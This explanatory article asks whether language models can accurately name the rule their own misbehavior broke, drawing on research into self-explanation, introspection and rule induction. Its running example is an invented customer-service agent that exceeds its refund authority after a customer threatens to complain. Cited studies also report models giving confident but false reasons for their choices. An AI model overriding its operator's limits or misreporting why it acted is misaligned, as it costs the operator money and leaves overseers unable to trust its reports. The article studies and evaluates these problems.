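# Can a language model state the rule its own misbehavior broke?

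## What does it mean for a model to name the rule it broke?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting likely continuations. Companies now let them take actions as well as write. A model with access to a shop's systems, for example, can look up orders, send messages and move money. Engineers call such a system an agent. When an agent does something it should not have done, the easiest way to find out what went wrong is to ask it, and the model will nearly always give a well-written answer. How useful that answer is depends on what the person wanted to know, because "why was that wrong?" can mean several different questions.

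In an invented case, a retailer runs a customer-service agent whose instructions forbid it to refund more than $100 without an approval code. A customer asks for a $140 refund and threatens to complain. Nobody has supplied a code, and the agent puts $140 on a gift card.

A manager who asks the model about this may want the norm, which is the standard that makes the refund misbehavior. Here, the norm is that refunds above $100 require a code. The manager may instead want the operative policy, which is the pattern the agent's behavior actually follows, whether or not anyone wrote it down. That policy might be "give customers what they want once they threaten to complain." The manager may also want to know what caused the failure in this particular conversation.

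Experiments can test both the policy and the cause. In a counterfactual test, the manager changes one part of the input, reruns the model and looks for a change in behavior. Suppose the agent asks for the code when the threat is removed, but sending the money to the customer's bank card instead of a gift card makes no difference. Suppose the agent also waives shipping fees and return deadlines for other customers who threaten to complain. Then the threat caused the failure, and the agent's policy is to give in to threats. Here is how some answers would compare with those facts.

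| The model's answer | Norm | Operative policy | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refunds above $100 need an approval code. I misread the amount." | right | missing | wrong |
| "The customer threatened to complain, so I broke the rule against refunds to gift cards." | wrong | missing | right |
| "I give way when customers threaten to complain, and this one did." | missing | right | right |
| "I did not follow company policy with enough care." | too vague | missing | missing |

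The rule against gift cards is an invented rule. It is plausible and fits the one known failure, but it would be wrong whenever a refund to a gift card is legitimate. "Follow company policy with care" is a generic rule. It would fit almost any failure and doesn't help predict the next one.

In this version of the story, the agent's policy matches the cause of the payout, but the two can differ. Suppose the agent resists threats in nearly every conversation, and paid out this time because the order database wrongly listed the customer as pre-approved. Then the agent has no policy of giving in to threats, and the threat didn't cause the payout. A model that gave the threat as its reason would be wrong about both the policy and the cause, even though most readers would have guessed the same explanation.

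Real systems show a related split between doing a task and explaining it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models two technical tasks and checked separately whether their changes worked and whether their stated reasons matched the measurements. In compiler optimization, where the measurements reveal little about what the machine is doing, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanation. In hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings for training another model), where much more is visible, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not tell from their fluency which kind of failure had occurred. The study covered only two tasks, and the 95% interval for the swing between them runs from 33 to 91 points, so its size is very uncertain.

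### Where the norm sits

In the refund case, the rule is in the prompt, the text that the operator gives the model along with the conversation. The model has to find the instruction that the refund violated, perhaps one of forty, and connect it to what the agent did. A person with the same text could do this too. Whether the model will then admit that it broke the rule, as researchers who elicit "confessions" want it to, is a separate question.

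Now suppose the retailer removes the instruction and instead fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The examples are thousands of old chats in which human staff asked for a code whenever the sum passed $100, and no sentence in them states the limit. If the agent breaks the norm anyway, it has no written rule to quote and has to put into words something it learned as a tendency. Models can do this at least some of the time. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models could sometimes state implicit policies or classification rules they had learned, and others in which training improved this skill.

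Training may teach the model to follow a policy that differs from the norm the retailer had in mind. If the staff in those old chats also gave in to angry customers, the agent may have learned to do that too. An accurate report of what it learned would then not correctly identify the norm it broke.

The hardest arrangement gives the model only penalties to go by. The retailer supplies a list of past refunds, marks the ones that drew a penalty and asks what rule they broke. Working out a general rule from labeled cases is rule induction. Say the list has three entries:

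- $90 to a bank card, no code: no penalty
- $200 to a bank card, with a code: no penalty
- $140 to a gift card, no code: penalty

The true norm fits the list of penalties, but so do "never refund to a gift card" and a rule that requires a code starting at $120. A hundred more entries like these would not settle which rule is right. A $60 refund to a gift card that drew no penalty would eliminate the gift-card rule, which is why researchers score rival rules on new cases where the rules disagree. Penalties can also reach a model as low rewards during training, in which case the model has no list to reread.

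Judge models, which are language models that grade another model's outputs, do much of the scoring in this field. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave judge models and human readers a related task: predicting how a model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without seeing the model's explanation.

### What a model can draw on when it answers

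The most obvious source of information is the transcript, which contains the instructions, the customer's messages, the record of the refund and the agent's own replies. This is enough to identify a norm stated in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of why the model broke it. The transcript shows the threat just before the refund, and it would show the same sequence if a database error had caused the violation. Reading the transcript also doesn't give the model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same records lacks.

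Training also changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The weights encode both the agent's habits and much of what people have written about habits, and the two can differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When asked how it added 36 and 59, the company's model Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Researchers who examined the computation found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Similarly, a customer-service model has presumably learned from many apologies for broken refund rules, so it can write another without drawing on anything about its own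 behavior. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) investigates whether what models say about their own nature also comes from their training text, by counting the relevant phrases in that text and tracking them across 66 saved stages of training.

A report could also draw on the model's activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes a particular text. Whatever led the agent to pay $140 acted through these values, so a report that drew on them would be the most valuable kind, but it is also the hardest kind to show that a model has given. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the report be accurate and that the internal state influence it directly, not through words the model has already produced. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails this test if it does so only because training taught it the phrase. An agent also fails if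 it rereads the chat, notices the threat and concludes that it must have given in.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic about self-explanations, the accounts a model gives of why it produced an output. It says they come from the same process as any other prediction, with no information about how that process ran.

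The source of a correct account matters because it determines when the account will stop being correct. An account based on the transcript goes wrong when the transcript is misleading. One drawn from other people's writing is reliable only while the agent fails for the same reasons as human clerks.

### When wording and purpose disagree

Many norms have two correct statements, one giving the rule's text and the other its purpose, though the discussion so far has assumed only one. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about how to apply an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. Hart thought the wording was enough to settle most cases. Fuller thought nobody could apply the rule without considering its purpose, and he asked whether it covered a wartime truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial.

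Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether ordinary people judge violations by a rule's text or its purpose. In one vignette, a man who wants to keep his apartment clean hangs up a sign that forbids shoes. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the text and the purpose, and a visitor with clean bare feet violates neither. Someone in brand-new shoes violates only the text, and someone who walks in barefoot and covered in mud violates only the purpose. Across four such rules and 200 participants, the estimated probability that a person would see a violation was .62 when only the text was broken and .22 when only the purpose was. The text therefore affected judgments more than the purpose did, but neither fully determined them.

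The balance also depended on what the experimenters asked. In a further study, participants who judged only whether someone had broken the rule rated the two kinds of case about the same (3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale). When participants also had to judge whether the person was morally blameworthy, the rating for text-only breaches rose to 4.58, while the rating for purpose-only breaches stayed at 3.45. If models are at all like people in this respect, the phrasing of the question should affect how a model answers when asked which rule it broke.

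Language models seem to consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether it was broken. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested 13 models on similar vignettes, some written after the first models' training cut-offs so that those models could not have memorized them. Text and purpose both affected every model's verdicts, but the models differed a good deal. When only the purpose was broken, Gemini Pro 1.5 found a violation in nearly half the cases and Claude 3 in about a fifth, so two judge models could read the same incident and disagree about whether there was any misbehavior to explain. Nunes and colleagues also looked at a small sample of the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. The reasoning was mostly based on the rule's text, even when only the purpose was at issue, and seldom mentioned purpose.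 If this holds in a larger sample, models' explanations usually leave out purpose even though it influences their verdicts.

The refund can be described both ways. "The agent refunded more than $100 without a code" follows the rule's wording. "The agent gave away a sum that needed someone's approval" follows its purpose, assuming the retailer wanted a human check on large payments. Both descriptions are defensible, but they lead to different verdicts if an agent pays the customer $70 twice, which complies with the wording but defeats the purpose. A manager who wants the model to name the norm has to decide whether a breach means violating the wording or the purpose, preferably before grading the answer.

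### The human precedent

People also give confident, false accounts of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

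Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember how they chose. For example, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to prefer it, but its place on a table is not. If so, outsiders should identify the causes as well as the people themselves do, and an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows confirmed this. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied details such as a spilled cup of coffee, rated the applicant, and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who saw only summaries of the details guessed the effects. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated .98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the participants' reports correlated −.31, and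 the observers did about as poorly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's would be.

That standard and the basic finding both apply directly to models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the stocking study. Researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to choose that position while giving other reasons in their written reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also expected reports to be right when the real influence is both conspicuous and plausible. A customer's threat is both, so a model will tend to name it, even when a database error was the real cause.

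The human evidence is well known but disputed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no research program that continued its work. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case doesn't test introspection, which is about the process of deciding and not about what caused that process to go as it did. A shopper could know well how they compared the stockings without knowing why they chose the last pair. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it does little to help the manager with the missing $140, who was asking about the cause.

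Models and people both give plausible false reasons, but this does not show that they arrive at them in the same way, and a shopper's embarrassment has no obvious counterpart in a model. The means of checking also differ. Each shopper chose once, so Nisbett and Wilson could only infer the effect of position from the pattern across a crowd, whereas the retailer can rerun the same model from the same point as often as it likes with one sentence removed. A single rerun is weak evidence, because outputs vary from run to run and, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, even deleting a comma can change them. The manager could instead compare the model's answer with the results of fifty runs with the threat and fifty without it.

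## How can a stated rule be shown to be correct, invented or too vague?

Suppose the retailer has penalized four refunds. All four went to gift cards, exceeded $100 and lacked an approval code. The manager asks the model which rule they broke, and it answers, "Never refund to a gift card." This is the invented rule from before, and it fits all four refunds. The true norm also fits them, as do "never refund more than $100" and "never refund anything without a code."

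### Why the known failures cannot settle the question

More examples of penalized refunds would eliminate some of these rules. A penalized refund to a bank card would show that the gift-card rule is at best incomplete. But no number of violations can eliminate a rule that is broader than the true one, because whatever breaks the true rule also breaks the broader one. A ban on all refunds above $100 would still fit after ten thousand violations. Refuting it would take only one unpenalized $200 refund that had a code.

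In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a result of this kind about learning languages, which he treated as sets of strings. Suppose the candidates include an endless series of ever larger languages, along with one that combines them all. If a learner sees only strings from the right language, no method is guaranteed to eventually identify it. Such a method can exist if the learner also sees strings marked as not belonging. The manager's list of penalties corresponds to the strings that belong, and the acceptable refunds, which the list leaves out, correspond to the strings that don't.

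People who see only failures often come up with false rules. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs that an image-recognition model had done badly on. The students described the kind of picture the model failed on, such as "broccoli on pizza." The researchers found a fresh sample of photographs matching each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on that sample was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the same object. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 70 (51%) were correct.

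Descriptions that fit more of the failures were no more likely to be correct. Where software had sorted the photographs into groups, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues think the sorting misled the students. It picks out errors, so a student might see the model fail on broccoli on pizza without seeing similar photographs that the model got right. They suggest that future tools look for examples that contradict the user's idea.

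Language models seem to have a similar weakness. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), the rules a model stated were often lists of features from earlier positive examples. Some of these lists came close to the true rule, but more did poorly.

### Scoring rival rules on new cases

The manager can separate the candidates by collecting 20 new refunds, including acceptable ones, and labeling each according to the true norm. Say the set contains:

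- 2 gift-card refunds above $100 without a code (violations)
- 4 bank-card refunds above $100 without a code (violations)
- 4 bank-card refunds above $100 with a code
- 4 gift-card refunds of $100 or less
- 6 bank-card refunds of $100 or less

An observer with no rule guesses "no violation" for every case and gets 14 right. Four other observers each receive one of the model's possible answers and use it to label the same cases.

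| Rule the observer receives | Cases flagged | Flagged correctly | Right out of 20 | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Above $100 without a code" | 6 | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| "Above $100" | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.33 |
| "Gift-card refunds" | 6 | 2 | 12 | −0.33 |
| "Be careful and follow policy" | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The observer given the gift-card rule makes eight mistakes: flagging four small refunds that were fine and missing four violations that went to bank cards. The observer advised to be careful has no reason to change any guess.

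The last column adapts a measure from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with an explanation minus the accuracy without it. The normalized version divides this by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the accuracy without a rule is 14/20, or 0.70, so the most any rule could add is 0.30. The four results follow directly:

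- "Above $100 without a code": (1.00 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 1
- "Above $100": (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.33
- "Gift-card refunds": (0.60 − 0.70) / 0.30 = −0.33
- "Be careful and follow policy": (0.70 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means the observer would have done better without it.

The published measure involves predicting a model's answers, not spotting violations. A predictor, usually another language model, sees a question, a model's answer and a related question. It predicts the model's answer to the related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase procedure. In the refund example, the observer predicts the retailer's labels instead, so the measure tests whether the model has named the norm.

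The score depends heavily on which new cases the manager chooses. If all six violations had been gift-card refunds and the other 14 refunds had gone to bank cards, the invented rule would have scored a perfect 1. In the set above, all three specific rules give the right label for eight of the 20 cases, so those cases don't distinguish between them. A random case from this set would agree with the gift-card rule 60% of the time, so a single test case is far too few. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) lists its use of one held-out example per trial as a limitation.

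Each mistake also affects the score more when there are fewer violations. With six violations among the 20 cases, each extra mistake lowers the score by a sixth of a point. With only one, an observer with no rule would get 19 cases right, and each extra mistake would lower the score by a full point. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable in this way when accuracy is high without an explanation.

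The score also doesn't distinguish between false alarms and missed violations. "Above $100" catches all six violations but raises four false alarms, which a retailer worried about fraud might accept. Its score would still be 0.33 if all four mistakes were missed violations instead.

### Testing the same sentence as an account of the agent's policy

A perfect score on the 20 cases shows that the model has named the norm, but not why the agent broke it, because the labels record only what the retailer allows. To find out what the agent does, the manager needs a counterfactual test in which the agent's behavior should change if the sentence is true.

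Of the four answers, "Gift-card refunds" was the worst statement of the norm. Read as a description of the agent's operative policy, it means "I skip the code when the money goes to a gift card." To test that, the manager can take the four failed conversations, change only the destination to a bank card, and rerun both versions 30 times. If the agent skips the code in nearly every gift-card run and hardly any bank-card run, the sentence describes its policy correctly, even though the retailer has no such rule. In the story as told earlier, the customer's threat made a difference and the destination didn't, so the sentence would be wrong about both the norm and the policy.

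John Stuart Mill described this kind of comparison in 1843 and called it the method of difference. It compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance, where the effect occurs in only one of the cases. He also described a method of agreement, which involves finding the one circumstance that all instances of an effect share. That method fails on the retailer's four refunds because they share at least three circumstances.

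Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the method of difference and used it to explain thousands of unexpected behaviors in language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds "min" to a random number below "max." Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, treating "max" as the upper limit. If the parameter names had misled the model, changing them should remove the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

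Further edits showed that the error mostly requires both "max" and "min". Renaming only "max" cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to about 7%. When the names were "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the error 57% of the time. It made the error just as often when it saw the function without the surrounding code, so the rest of the program wasn't the cause.

Because a model's replies vary, small differences between batches can be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing a behavior only if the behavior's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points. They counted it as having no effect if the shift was 15 points or less, and excluded edits that fell in between.

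This variation also limits how well any account of a policy can score. If an agent pays out in 60% of identical reruns, even an observer who understands it perfectly will often guess wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.7 would be close to the best possible for Qwen3-32B.

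### How the choice of edits can spoil the test

Many studies change one feature of the input at a time. Mayne and colleagues object that this misses features that matter only in combination. For example, an agent might give in only to customers who both threaten to complain and mention years of loyalty. If the original conversation contained neither, adding either one alone would never reveal the policy.

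Larger or freer edits can instead produce unrealistic cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, the edited versions had medically inconsistent details. A model's answer about such a record reveals little about how it handles real ones.

An edit can also change the original so much that the explanation no longer applies. In an example that Mayne and colleagues borrow, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Someone then predicts whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The prediction depends on the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which an accurate explanation of the first answer need not include.

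Their solution was to use real records that differed from the original in at most two features. When they allowed more differences, the gain shrank. Two studies that edit their inputs to different degrees could therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues were stricter and tried to exclude any edit that changed more than one factor. The two studies have different aims. An edit that changes both the size and the destination of a refund can test whether an explanation predicts the agent's behavior, but it can't show which change mattered. Identifying the cause requires an edit that changes only one factor, or a series of edits that separates the effects of size and destination.

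Karvonen and colleagues also removed edits whose effects didn't recur when an agent carried out the same described change again. Some behavior shifts with minor changes in wording, such as a story's main character becoming Anna instead of Sarah. They also excluded explanations that were too vague. Their main results therefore apply to behaviors with a fairly definite cause, though the results were much the same without the filters.

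It also matters who chooses the edits. A model can propose its own by showing what change to the input would have changed its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of prompting for these edits. When the prompt had the model pick out the words that looked like evidence before editing them, the edits were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful to the model's actual behavior. If a manager lets the agent decide which counterfactuals to run, the results may be convincing but point to the wrong cause.

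### Ruling out answers that would fit any model

The advice to "be careful and follow policy" scores 0 because it predicts nothing. A vague answer is harder to catch when it does improve predictions. "I tend to give way when customers push back" might do so for nearly any customer-service agent, so it could be true and useful without showing that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

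Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, test whether a model's estimates of its own behavior show self-knowledge by asking it the same question about "capable AI agents in general." In one of their nine evaluations, a user disputes a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers measure how often the model backs down in each academic subject. The model estimates these rates for itself and, separately, for AI agents in general. If the general estimates match the model's behavior as well as its self-estimates do, the accuracy of the self-estimates is not evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar mostly found that the general estimates did match as well.

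The control is informative only if models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the distinctive share of a model's behavior as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. If the other models' average predicts this model's rates as well as the noise allows, r equals c and the distinctive share is 0. The share was about 0.04 for exam ability, since models tend to do badly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for evaluations of whether agents follow policy. A tie between the two kinds of estimate therefore means little for exam ability and much more for policy following.

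Another control replaces the model's explanation with one from a different model, because almost any explanation might help a predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, when the model kept its original answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Some of the improvement could have come from reading any well-written defense of the original answer.

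To separate this effect from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The answers must match, because an explanation of a different answer would mislead the predictor simply because the answer differed. If the model's own explanation still leads to better predictions, it contains something the substitute lacks.

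In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked both models about a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure, and this time the models disagreed. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

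The manager can run the same check by showing the refund conversation to another model and asking it why the agent paid. The second model plays the role of the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. If its answer predicts the agent's reruns as well as the agent's own answer does, the agent's answer could have come from the transcript alone.

The test cases should also include some where the obvious cause made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this with posts in which people describe a personal dispute and ask who was in the wrong. A user added an opinion to each post before asking a model for its verdict. Removing the opinion would have changed the verdict in half the cases. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the conversations as an outside observer, blamed the opinion every time, so it was right in half the cases, which is no better than chance. Similarly, an agent that blames the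 customer's threat whenever there is one would look perceptive if the manager investigated only the refunds where the threat had worked.

### When a judge model compares two rules

Researchers can also have a judge model decide whether the stated rule means the same as the true one, without testing it on new cases. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) does this because a legal rule can be correctly worded in many ways, and its researchers checked 114 of the judge's verdicts by hand. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points to models' descriptions of hidden rules in text games. Two people also scored 99 of these descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with them was 0.84 and 0.79, and their agreement with each other was about 0.80. The study tested separately whether the models could play the games efficiently, so a good description didn't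 count as evidence of good play.

Even when a judge model agrees with human graders, both may overlook the same small difference. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on differences that the researchers introduced themselves. They took biological explanations written as chains of causes and either reworded an explanation or replaced one step. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly treated every reworded version as the same explanation. It called the two explanations different in 83% of pairs when the researchers had replaced the first cause in the chain, but in only 13% when they had replaced a step in the middle.

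The judge's instructions made a large difference. With no definition of "the same mechanism," it detected a new first cause in 38% of the pairs that had one. When it had to compare the starting event, the route and the outcome separately, the figure rose to 96%. Even with those instructions, it labeled only 21% of the pairs with a new middle step as different. Some of its "same" verdicts on the rest may be reasonable, since people can disagree about how much of a mechanism has to change before it becomes a different one.

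Rules can differ in equally small ways. "Refunds above $100 are not allowed without a code" and "refunds above $100 are not allowed" share most of their words and lead to the same verdict on all four of the original failures, so a judge could easily treat the second as a shorter version of the first. But the two rules lead to different verdicts on four of the 20 new cases, all of them large refunds with a valid code. A judge instructed to compare the amount, the destination and the need for a code separately would be less likely to miss the difference. The manager could also give both rules to an observer and ask whether each allows a $200 refund that has a code.

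## Can a language model work out a hidden rule from examples?

A model has to find the rule behind its penalties before it can state it. Researchers can test this step separately by asking the model to use feedback to find a hidden rule unrelated to itself, such as a rule about numbers. A model that fails this test will probably also fail to find the rule behind its own penalties, unless it already knows that rule from its training text.

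### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find it. They proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down why they chose each one, and the experimenter said whether each set fit the rule. They could announce a rule at any time, and a wrong answer didn't end the session.

A typical player suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, so the player announces that rule. But the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow, because it also gets a yes.

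Six of the 29 people were right at their first announcement, and 21 eventually found the rule. According to Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Failing to Falsify*, people who were right the first time had tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fit it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

Psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that it is often sensible to try cases that should fit the rule if the guess is right. They called this positive testing. Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. In the refund example, the retailer penalizes refunds above $100 that lack a code. A positive test is a refund that should draw a penalty if the guess is right, and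 a negative test is one that shouldn't.

| Guess: these refunds draw a penalty | Compared with the true rule | Result that refutes the guess | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card refunds above $100 without a code | narrower | $140 to a bank card without a code draws a penalty | negative |
| Refunds above $100 | broader | $200 with a code draws no penalty | positive |
| Gift-card refunds | overlapping | $60 to a gift card draws no penalty | positive |
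| Gift-card refunds | overlapping | $140 to a bank card without a code draws a penalty | negative |

Positive tests are useless only when the guess is narrower than the true rule. Most players of Wason's game make such a guess, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a rule much more specific than "increasing."

An agent that learns on the job runs these tests on real refunds. If its guess about the rule is too narrow, it will find out by making another forbidden refund. If the guess is too broad, it will turn down legitimate refunds and may never find out, since the only informative test is to make a refund it believes is forbidden.

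### Language models in the same game

The 2-4-6 task is very likely in models' training data, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) rebuilds it with categories of things. One game starts with a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is the broader "animals." The player has 20 turns. On each turn, it either announces an answer or gives its current guess and proposes three new items. A second copy of the same model is given the rule and checks whether the items fit it.

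Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning. GPT-5-Nano won 12% and Qwen3.5-9B won 21%.

Across the 12 models, those that won more games tended to use a smaller share of positive tests (a rank correlation of −0.78). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Stronger models might be better at both testing and guessing, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also analyzed all 1,200 games in a way that allowed for differences between models. Games with more positive tests were still much more likely to end in a loss. Wrong answers from the second copy made no clear difference to the outcome.

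Another model, GPT-5-Mini, then labeled how each guess related to the true category. Nearly every model guessed too narrowly on more than half its turns, as the game's design would suggest. Lost games had a larger share of overlapping guesses than won games, and for GPT-5.2-Chat the difference was 27 percentage points. A player can fix a narrow guess by widening it, but an overlapping guess, like the retailer's gift-card rule, needs widening in one place and narrowing in another.

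Some guesses, such as "all items start with the letter a," were about the items' spelling rather than their meaning. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost.

Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's three-number format but varied the rules. Each game began with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which was the answer. For example, in −9, 55, −71, all the numbers are odd, the middle number is the largest, the signs are mixed, and one number is a multiple of 3. On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule and proposed a test. The study covered eight models: Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 models played both with and without reasoning, which made 11 runs of 80 games each.

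Success at finding the hidden rule ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every run, the model tried more sets that fit its guess than sets that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, compared with 1.79 for the quickest solvers in Wason's study.

### What improved the testing

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. For "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick one property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. For "Dual-Goal", they asked it for two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers everything DAX excludes. The feedback was "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so numbers that broke one rule became an example of the other.

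In the six runs with reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five runs without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Keeping track of two rules at once may be too much for a model that can't write out its working.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests the same models had produced under Think-in-Opposites, so that they would look for counterexamples without being told to. This training carried over to a game about which objects switch on a machine. It also helped Qwen3-8B with competition mathematics. When told its answer was wrong and given up to five more tries, the trained version solved 60% of the problems on one test, compared with 33% for the original. Qwen3-32B improved only from 73% to 80%, which could have been chance.

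These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that looking for counterexamples helps, but that isn't the whole explanation. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though a smaller share of its tests looked for counterexamples (the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14). Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

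### Searching for a rule when the examples are fixed

A model that has only the retailer's list of past refunds can't propose new ones and see what happens. It can still generate candidate rules and check them against the list, a method called hypothesis search. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* tested a version that used GPT-4o. The model saw up to ten examples of a list of numbers before and after a hidden transformation, such as removing duplicates and sorting the rest. The search then went as follows:

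1. GPT-4o proposes 64 rules in ordinary words.
2. It condenses them into eight.
3. It writes eight short programs for each of those rules.
4. A computer runs the programs on the examples. If a program fails, GPT-4o sees the error and revises it, up to three times.
5. The program that fits the most examples makes a prediction about a new list.

On 100 hidden rules, the search predicted 49% of the new lists correctly on average. GPT-4o predicted 36% correctly when it wrote a program directly, and people predicted 52%.

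Most failures began at the first step. In more than half the trials, none of the 64 proposals was correct, so checking them could not have found the true rule. Condensing also lost the correct rule in 26% of the trials where GPT-4o had found it. When the stated rule was wrong, revising the program made it fit all the examples only 4.3% of the time. The revisions mainly fixed programming errors.

The trials also show that a program can fit every known example and still get a new list wrong. When a program fit every example, the search got the new list right about 98% of the time if the correct rule had survived condensing, but only about 29% of the time if GPT-4o had never proposed that rule.

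A correct answer on the one new list was also weak evidence that a program matched the true rule. A judge model classified 45% of the programs that answered correctly as not matching the rule, though it may have made mistakes.

### Stating a rule and recalling one

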